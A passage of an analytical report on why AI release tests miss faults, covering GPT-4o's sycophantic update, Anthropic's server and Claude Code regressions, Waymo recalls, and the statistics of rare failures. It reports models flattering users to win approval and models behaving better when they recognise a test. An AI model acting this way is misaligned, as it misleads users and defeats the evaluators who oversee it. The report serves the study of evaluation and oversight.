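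Detailed guides for assessors can also leave out the central measurement. Buscemi and colleagues list seven checks for Article 15, including stress tests, detection of changes in the data, red teaming and a way to hand control to a human. Most of them cover whether the provider has carried out a test or put a safeguard in place, and none sets a result the system must reach. The only check under accuracy is calibration, which means the system's stated confidence matches how often it is right. Software that gave every patient a 2.2% chance of a collapsed lung would be perfectly calibrated at a hospital where 2.2% of patients have one, but it would never find a case. Elsewhere in the guide, Buscemi and colleagues ask providers to compile evidence of performance, and they do not present their list of checks as exhaustive. An assessor who uses it should also ask how many of the known cases the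 system found, which is the first result in the X-ray maker's gate record.

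## What a passed gate cannot prove

If the maker of the X-ray software retrains its model and the next candidate meets every condition in the pass rule, the evidence record proves only that this version passed these tests, not that it will work well in hospitals. The language model developers OpenAI and Anthropic have published detailed accounts of changes that passed their tests and then made their products worse. In two cases, regulators acted on what Waymo's driverless cars did in traffic.

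### A property that nobody measured

On 24 April 2025 OpenAI began rolling out an update to GPT-4o, a language model used in ChatGPT. The update made the model sycophantic, meaning that it gave answers geared to pleasing users even when this was bad for them. It validated doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions, according to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025). About 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week, according to OpenAI's first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

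Before releasing the update, OpenAI ran offline tests on mathematics, coding, chat performance and personality, and safety tests that mostly concerned harm by malicious users. Experienced staff tried the model by hand, and a small number of users received it in an A/B test, which compares two versions in live use. The offline results generally looked good, and the users seemed to like the new version. Some of the staff thought its behaviour "felt" slightly off, but OpenAI gave more weight to the users' response and released it.

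OpenAI had discussed the risk of sycophancy for some time and had researchers working on related problems, but none of the release tests measured it. A stricter threshold or a larger test set would therefore not have stopped the update.

The update also combined several changes that had each looked beneficial alone. One rewarded the model for the kind of answer users mark with a thumbs-up. OpenAI's early assessment was that the combination weakened the main training signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. By Sunday 27 April, early use and user feedback had made the problem clear. OpenAI changed the model's instructions that night and began restoring the previous version the next day.

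### A tested model on faulty servers

In August and early September 2025, three faults in Anthropic's servers made its Claude models give worse answers, although the models had not changed. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* describes the checks that failed to catch them: benchmarks, safety tests, performance measurements, trials by engineers and a canary release to small groups.

The first fault sent some requests for the Sonnet 4 model to servers set up for much longer inputs. It affected 0.8% of requests from 5 August, but a routine change in how traffic was distributed made it worse, and it affected 16% in the worst hour, on 31 August. The second fault occasionally put Thai or Chinese characters into answers to English questions. The third sometimes removed the most probable next word from consideration. Engineers had exposed it by removing an old workaround because they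 believed they had fixed the underlying problem. It appeared only in certain configurations, and the same prompt could work once and fail the next time.

Anthropic says its tests missed the decline because Claude often recovers from an isolated mistake and because the company relied too heavily on noisy evaluations. To see roughly how much noise matters, suppose a model normally answers 90% of 1,000 test questions correctly, and the test runs on the live servers. If 0.8% of requests go to the wrong server and all of those answers are wrong, the score falls by only about 0.7 percentage points, less than its standard error of 0.95. A test on a correctly configured server would not show any fall.

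The 0.8% figure does not show how unevenly the harm was spread. About 30% of users of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, had at least one message sent to the wrong kind of server, and their later messages were likely to go to the same server. Users began to complain in early August, but Anthropic could not at first distinguish their reports from the usual variation in feedback. It began deploying a routing fix on 4 September and finished on its own platforms by 16 September.

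Claude Code had further problems in March and April 2026, which Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traces to three changes.

| Change | Result before release | Result in use |
|---|---|---|
| Less reasoning by default | Slightly worse results but much faster answers on most tasks | Users found the product less intelligent |
| Deletion of old reasoning after an idle hour | Passed code reviews, automated tests and use by staff | A bug kept deleting reasoning on every later turn, so the agent became forgetful and repetitive |
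| An instruction to write shorter messages | No decline in several weeks of testing | Worse code |

The tests correctly measured the effects of the first change, but no test score could show whether users would accept them, and Anthropic misjudged this. The second change failed only in sessions that had been idle for more than an hour, so a test that always started a fresh session could not find the bug. Anthropic's staff were also using different builds from the public (InfoQ, 2026).

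The third change is the easiest to blame on a weak gate. Anthropic later ran a broader set of tests, and one of them showed a 3% drop for both models tested. If that means 3 percentage points, and results with and without the instruction differed on 10% of tasks, a paired test would need about 680 tasks for an 80% chance of detecting the drop. Anthropic now plans to run a broad set of tests for every change to Claude Code's system prompt, the standing instructions given to the model.

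### Effects that build up with use

A test usually scores one answer or one short session, while some harms develop over weeks. A person may enjoy flattery in a single conversation and still make worse decisions after a month of it. *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), a post on OpenAI's community forum, quotes the company's first statement on the model, in which OpenAI said it had focused too much on short-term feedback and had not fully accounted for how people's use of ChatGPT changes over time.

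The X-ray software could have a similar effect on radiologists. Suppose it misses 7 of every 100 collapsed lungs, and radiologists at first find 80% of those misses when they read the unflagged images. The software and the radiologists together then miss only 1.4 of the 100. After a year of relying on the software, the radiologists read unflagged images less carefully and find only half of its misses, so 3.5 are missed. The software's sensitivity is still 93%, so any gate run on stored images would give the same result as before. To detect the change, the hospital would have to follow patients and compare the radiologists' results over time.

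### School buses and closed freeway lanes

In August 2025 Waymo released driving software with a new method of predicting what other road users would do. The software already had a feature that stopped its cars from obstructing buses. With the two combined, a car that had stopped for a school bus could calculate that it was in the way and drive on while the bus still had its red lights flashing or its stop arm out. Waymo explained this in *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), filed with NHTSA, the US road-safety regulator.

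In *NTSB Investigates Waymo School Bus Incidents*, Koopman asked whether such behaviour was new and, if so, how it had got through validation. The filing shows that the behaviour first appeared with the August release, but it does not describe the tests that the release went through.

Waymo wrote a correction and, "following successful validation", installed it on all 3,067 affected vehicles between 5 and 17 November. In November 2026 NHTSA opened a review of whether the correction worked, because most of the incidents happened after Waymo said the correction was complete, according to Reuters' *US opens probe into 2,895 Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (2026). In at least one of the later incidents, the car stopped for the bus and prompted a remote operator to confirm whether it was a school bus with active signals. The operator wrongly answered no, and the car drove past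 (The Star, *NTSB says Waymo robotaxis illegally passed stopped school buses in new incidents*, 2026). A test of the driving software alone would not cover the operator's error, because the system in use includes the operator.

On 11 November 2026, the California Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) barred Waymo's driverless cars from all freeways in the state. Three of the cars had entered an active construction closure on 5 November, and another tried to bypass highway patrol vehicles holding back traffic the next day, according to the Associated Press's *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways* (2026). Similar incidents had occurred on 18 May. Waymo then recalled 3,871 vehicles and restricted freeway driving while it worked on the software, according to a recall notice from NHTSA (2026). The DMV told KQED, in *‘Hazard to Public Safety’*, that the November incidents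 came after these restrictions and corrective actions.

Waymo has since stopped freeway driving in other states too, and in late November it was still working on a remedy for closed lanes, according to Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026). It reported no collisions or injuries from these events.

The incidents do not show whether Waymo's release tests missed the fault. The company may have known of a remaining risk and accepted it. The DMV based its order on what the cars did in traffic, and it will lift the restriction only when Waymo shows that its corrective action works.

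### How many trials a rare harm requires

*Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026) reports that Waymo counted eight closed-lane incidents between 1 October and 6 November and three more on 9 November, in a fleet of 4,488 vehicles. If every vehicle was in service every day, that is about one incident per 16,000 vehicle-days. The rate must have been higher among cars that used freeways, but at the fleet-wide rate, a trial of 100 cars over ten days would have had a 94% chance of producing no incidents.

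A test without failures therefore proves only that failures are rarer than some limit. As in the attack tests on the hospital's assistant, the 95% upper limit is the failure rate p at which n independent trials would have a 5% chance of producing no failures:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives p ≈ 3/n

The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is about −3. To show that a failure occurs less than once in 100,000 trials, a maker needs 3/n to be at most 1/100,000, so it needs about 300,000 trials without a failure. Each failure raises the number of trials needed.

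| Failures in the test | Trials needed to show a rate below 1 in 100,000 |
|---|---|
| 0 | 300,000 |
| 1 | 474,000 |
| 2 | 630,000 |

A system that only just meets the requirement will usually fail such a test. Even a system with a true failure rate of 1 in 200,000, half the limit, has only a 22% chance of getting through 300,000 trials without a failure. To have an 80% chance, it would need a true rate of about 1 in 1.3 million.

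Suppose the X-ray maker worries that the software might attach a result to the wrong patient. Its main test set has 2,500 images, and the test finds no mix-ups. The upper limit is 3/2,500, or 0.12%. For hospitals that take a million X-rays a year, the test result is consistent with up to 1,200 mix-ups a year.

The maker needs far fewer test cases if it knows when the harm occurs. Suppose mix-ups happen only when two patients with the same name are in the hospital, which is true for one X-ray in 1,000. If the software fails on fewer than 1% of those X-rays, it fails on fewer than 1 in 100,000 overall. The maker can show this with 300 test cases involving patients who share a name, instead of 300,000 ordinary ones. This works only if the maker has identified every situation that causes mix-ups. If they also happen when a scanner's clock is wrong, neither the 300 cases nor 300,000 cases from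 hospitals with correct clocks would reveal it.

### The provider's choices and incentives

The provider usually chooses the test, the threshold and when to test, and it also wants the release to pass. This conflict of interest matters even if the provider does not cheat. Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues mention a skin-cancer app that claims to detect melanoma with "99.8% accuracy". That figure means little for such a rare disease. They also warn that providers may rely on tests that compare models with one another and pay too little attention to the harm a model could do in actual use.

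A developer that chooses when to test also decides which changes get a full test. OpenAI publishes its safety testing for big launches. It expected the April update to be fairly subtle and did not announce it proactively, but later concluded that there is no such thing as a "small" launch. The X-ray maker could run its full gate in October, then reword the assistant's instructions in November and treat that as a minor change, without repeating the full test.

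Once releases depend on a metric, developers work to raise it, and it becomes a weaker measure of what it stood for. Economists call this Goodhart's law. For example, OpenAI trained the GPT-4o update partly on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and included those ratings among the metrics in its A/B tests. A model that had learned to win approval would do well on that metric. Reusing one test set has a similar effect, even when the metric is sound.

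In experiments since 2025, leading language models have also distinguished test conversations from real ones much better than chance. Developers' safety reports describe models that wrote in their reasoning that a scenario looked like a test, and some models behaved better when they recognised a test. This affects tests of conduct most, such as whether a model deceives users or refuses dangerous requests, and does not affect tests of the X-ray classifier, which cannot tell when it is being tested.

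Suppose the hospital's assistant gives forbidden treatment advice in 8% of attempts during ordinary use, but in 1% of attempts that it recognises as tests. If it recognises 80% of the test attempts, the gate measures 0.8 × 1% + 0.2 × 8%, or 2.4%. The assistant would pass a 5% limit that it exceeds in ordinary use. Adding more test cases of the same kind would make the 2.4% estimate more precise, but it would still be too low. The maker could make the tests more realistic, for instance by basing them on real requests from staff, and check whether the assistant behaves the same way after release.

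### What the gate still does well

Defenders of release gates can accept all these cases and still value gates, mainly because they catch known faults every time with little effort. Once a fault has occurred, developers can test for it. OpenAI has added tests for sycophancy to its release process, and Anthropic has added one for unexpected characters. A later update with the same fault should now fail before anyone uses it. The broader tests did detect the drop caused by Claude Code's shorter messages, so that case supports improving the gate.

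The published cases also overrepresent the bad releases that gates miss. A bad release that gets through may produce headlines and a public explanation, while one that the gate blocks usually stays internal. Maiorano's chatbot gate, for example, rejected two versions that ordinary software tests would have passed. Public failures alone therefore don't show what share of bad releases gates stop.

A gate also makes the maker's choices visible. If the maker declares its threshold, as Governance-as-Code requires, critics can at least object to it. But Paul and Nandy accept that some risks can be identified only after a system is in wide use.

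This is a good reason to run a gate, but not to treat a pass as proof of safety. Someone reading the record can easily question a 90% sensitivity threshold, but will find the record much less useful for identifying a condition that the maker never thought of.

### Outside testers, secret tests and field data

Outside testers have found serious problems that makers missed or described differently, as the University of Michigan did when it tested the Epic sepsis model. In 2014, researchers at West Virginia University tested two Volkswagen diesel cars on ordinary roads and reported that they emitted far more nitrogen oxides than US limits allowed. The following year, Volkswagen admitted that its cars had software that recognised the official laboratory test and reduced emissions during the test.

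In a published audit of 6,852 Claude Code session files with 234,760 tool calls (steps where the agent uses another program), Stella Laurenzo found that the agent had moved from studying the code first to editing it first. Anthropic's account does not confirm every claim in the audit, according to InfoQ, but the symptoms match closely.

Most of this evidence comes from products already in use. There is less evidence that outside testers would stop a bad release, and they would need the power to block it. OpenAI's own expert testers noticed that something was wrong with GPT-4o, but the company released it anyway. It has since committed to blocking releases based on such judgements, even when the metrics look good.

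**Secret tests held by a regulator** would take the choice of test away from the provider and keep the questions out of training data. NIST's evaluation programme works this way, but it is too new to show whether secrecy leads to safer products. The best evidence so far comes from machine-learning competitions, where sealed test sets have revealed models tuned too closely to the public test set. Under the AI Act, the European Commission is to encourage the development of benchmarks for accuracy and robustness, but Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues consider it uncertain whether anyone is developing them.

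A secret test works best against gaming. It could have helped with GPT-4o only if it had measured sycophancy, and it would have missed Anthropic's routing error if the regulator had run it on a correctly configured server. A regulator would have to test the live product to learn about the version people use.

**Field data** has the most evidence behind it, because it exposed most of the faults described here. The table shows how long that took.

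| Fault | Reached users | How it came to light | Correction began |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sycophancy in GPT-4o | 24 April 2025 | Monitoring of early use and feedback | 27 April |
| Claude routing error | 5 August 2025 | User reports | 4 September |
| Waymo cars passing school buses | Mid-September 2025 | Waymo's field monitoring | 5 November |
| Claude Code losing its reasoning | 26 March 2026 | User reports | 10 April |
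| Claude Code's shorter messages | 16 April 2026 | Broader tests after user reports | 20 April |

The obvious drawback of relying on field data is that people encounter a fault before developers find it. The data can also be hard to interpret. Anthropic's privacy rules limited engineers' access to the conversations they needed to examine, and some of GPT-4o's users liked the behaviour that OpenAI later withdrew.

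A regulator gets only the field data that somebody sends it. When a Waymo car struck a child near a school in January 2026, a report under NHTSA's standing order on crashes prompted the investigation (NHTSA, *Waymo AV striking a child in the area of a school*, 2026). But media reports prompted the first investigation of cars passing school buses (NHTSA, *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus*, 2025). A duty to report crashes does not cover a car that illegally passes a bus without hitting anyone, so the regulator also has to define which near misses a company must report.

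The X-ray maker could ask its customer hospitals to return the radiologists' findings for every image, flagged or not. If the hospitals take 50,000 chest X-rays a month and 2.2% show a collapsed lung, the maker gets about 1,100 positive cases a month, more than twice as many as in its test set. A fall in sensitivity from 93% to 90% would be almost four times the standard error, so the maker would probably notice it within a month. The figures would still omit any collapse that both the software and the radiologist missed. To find some of these, the hospitals could have a second radiologist reread a random sample of the images that neither had flagged.
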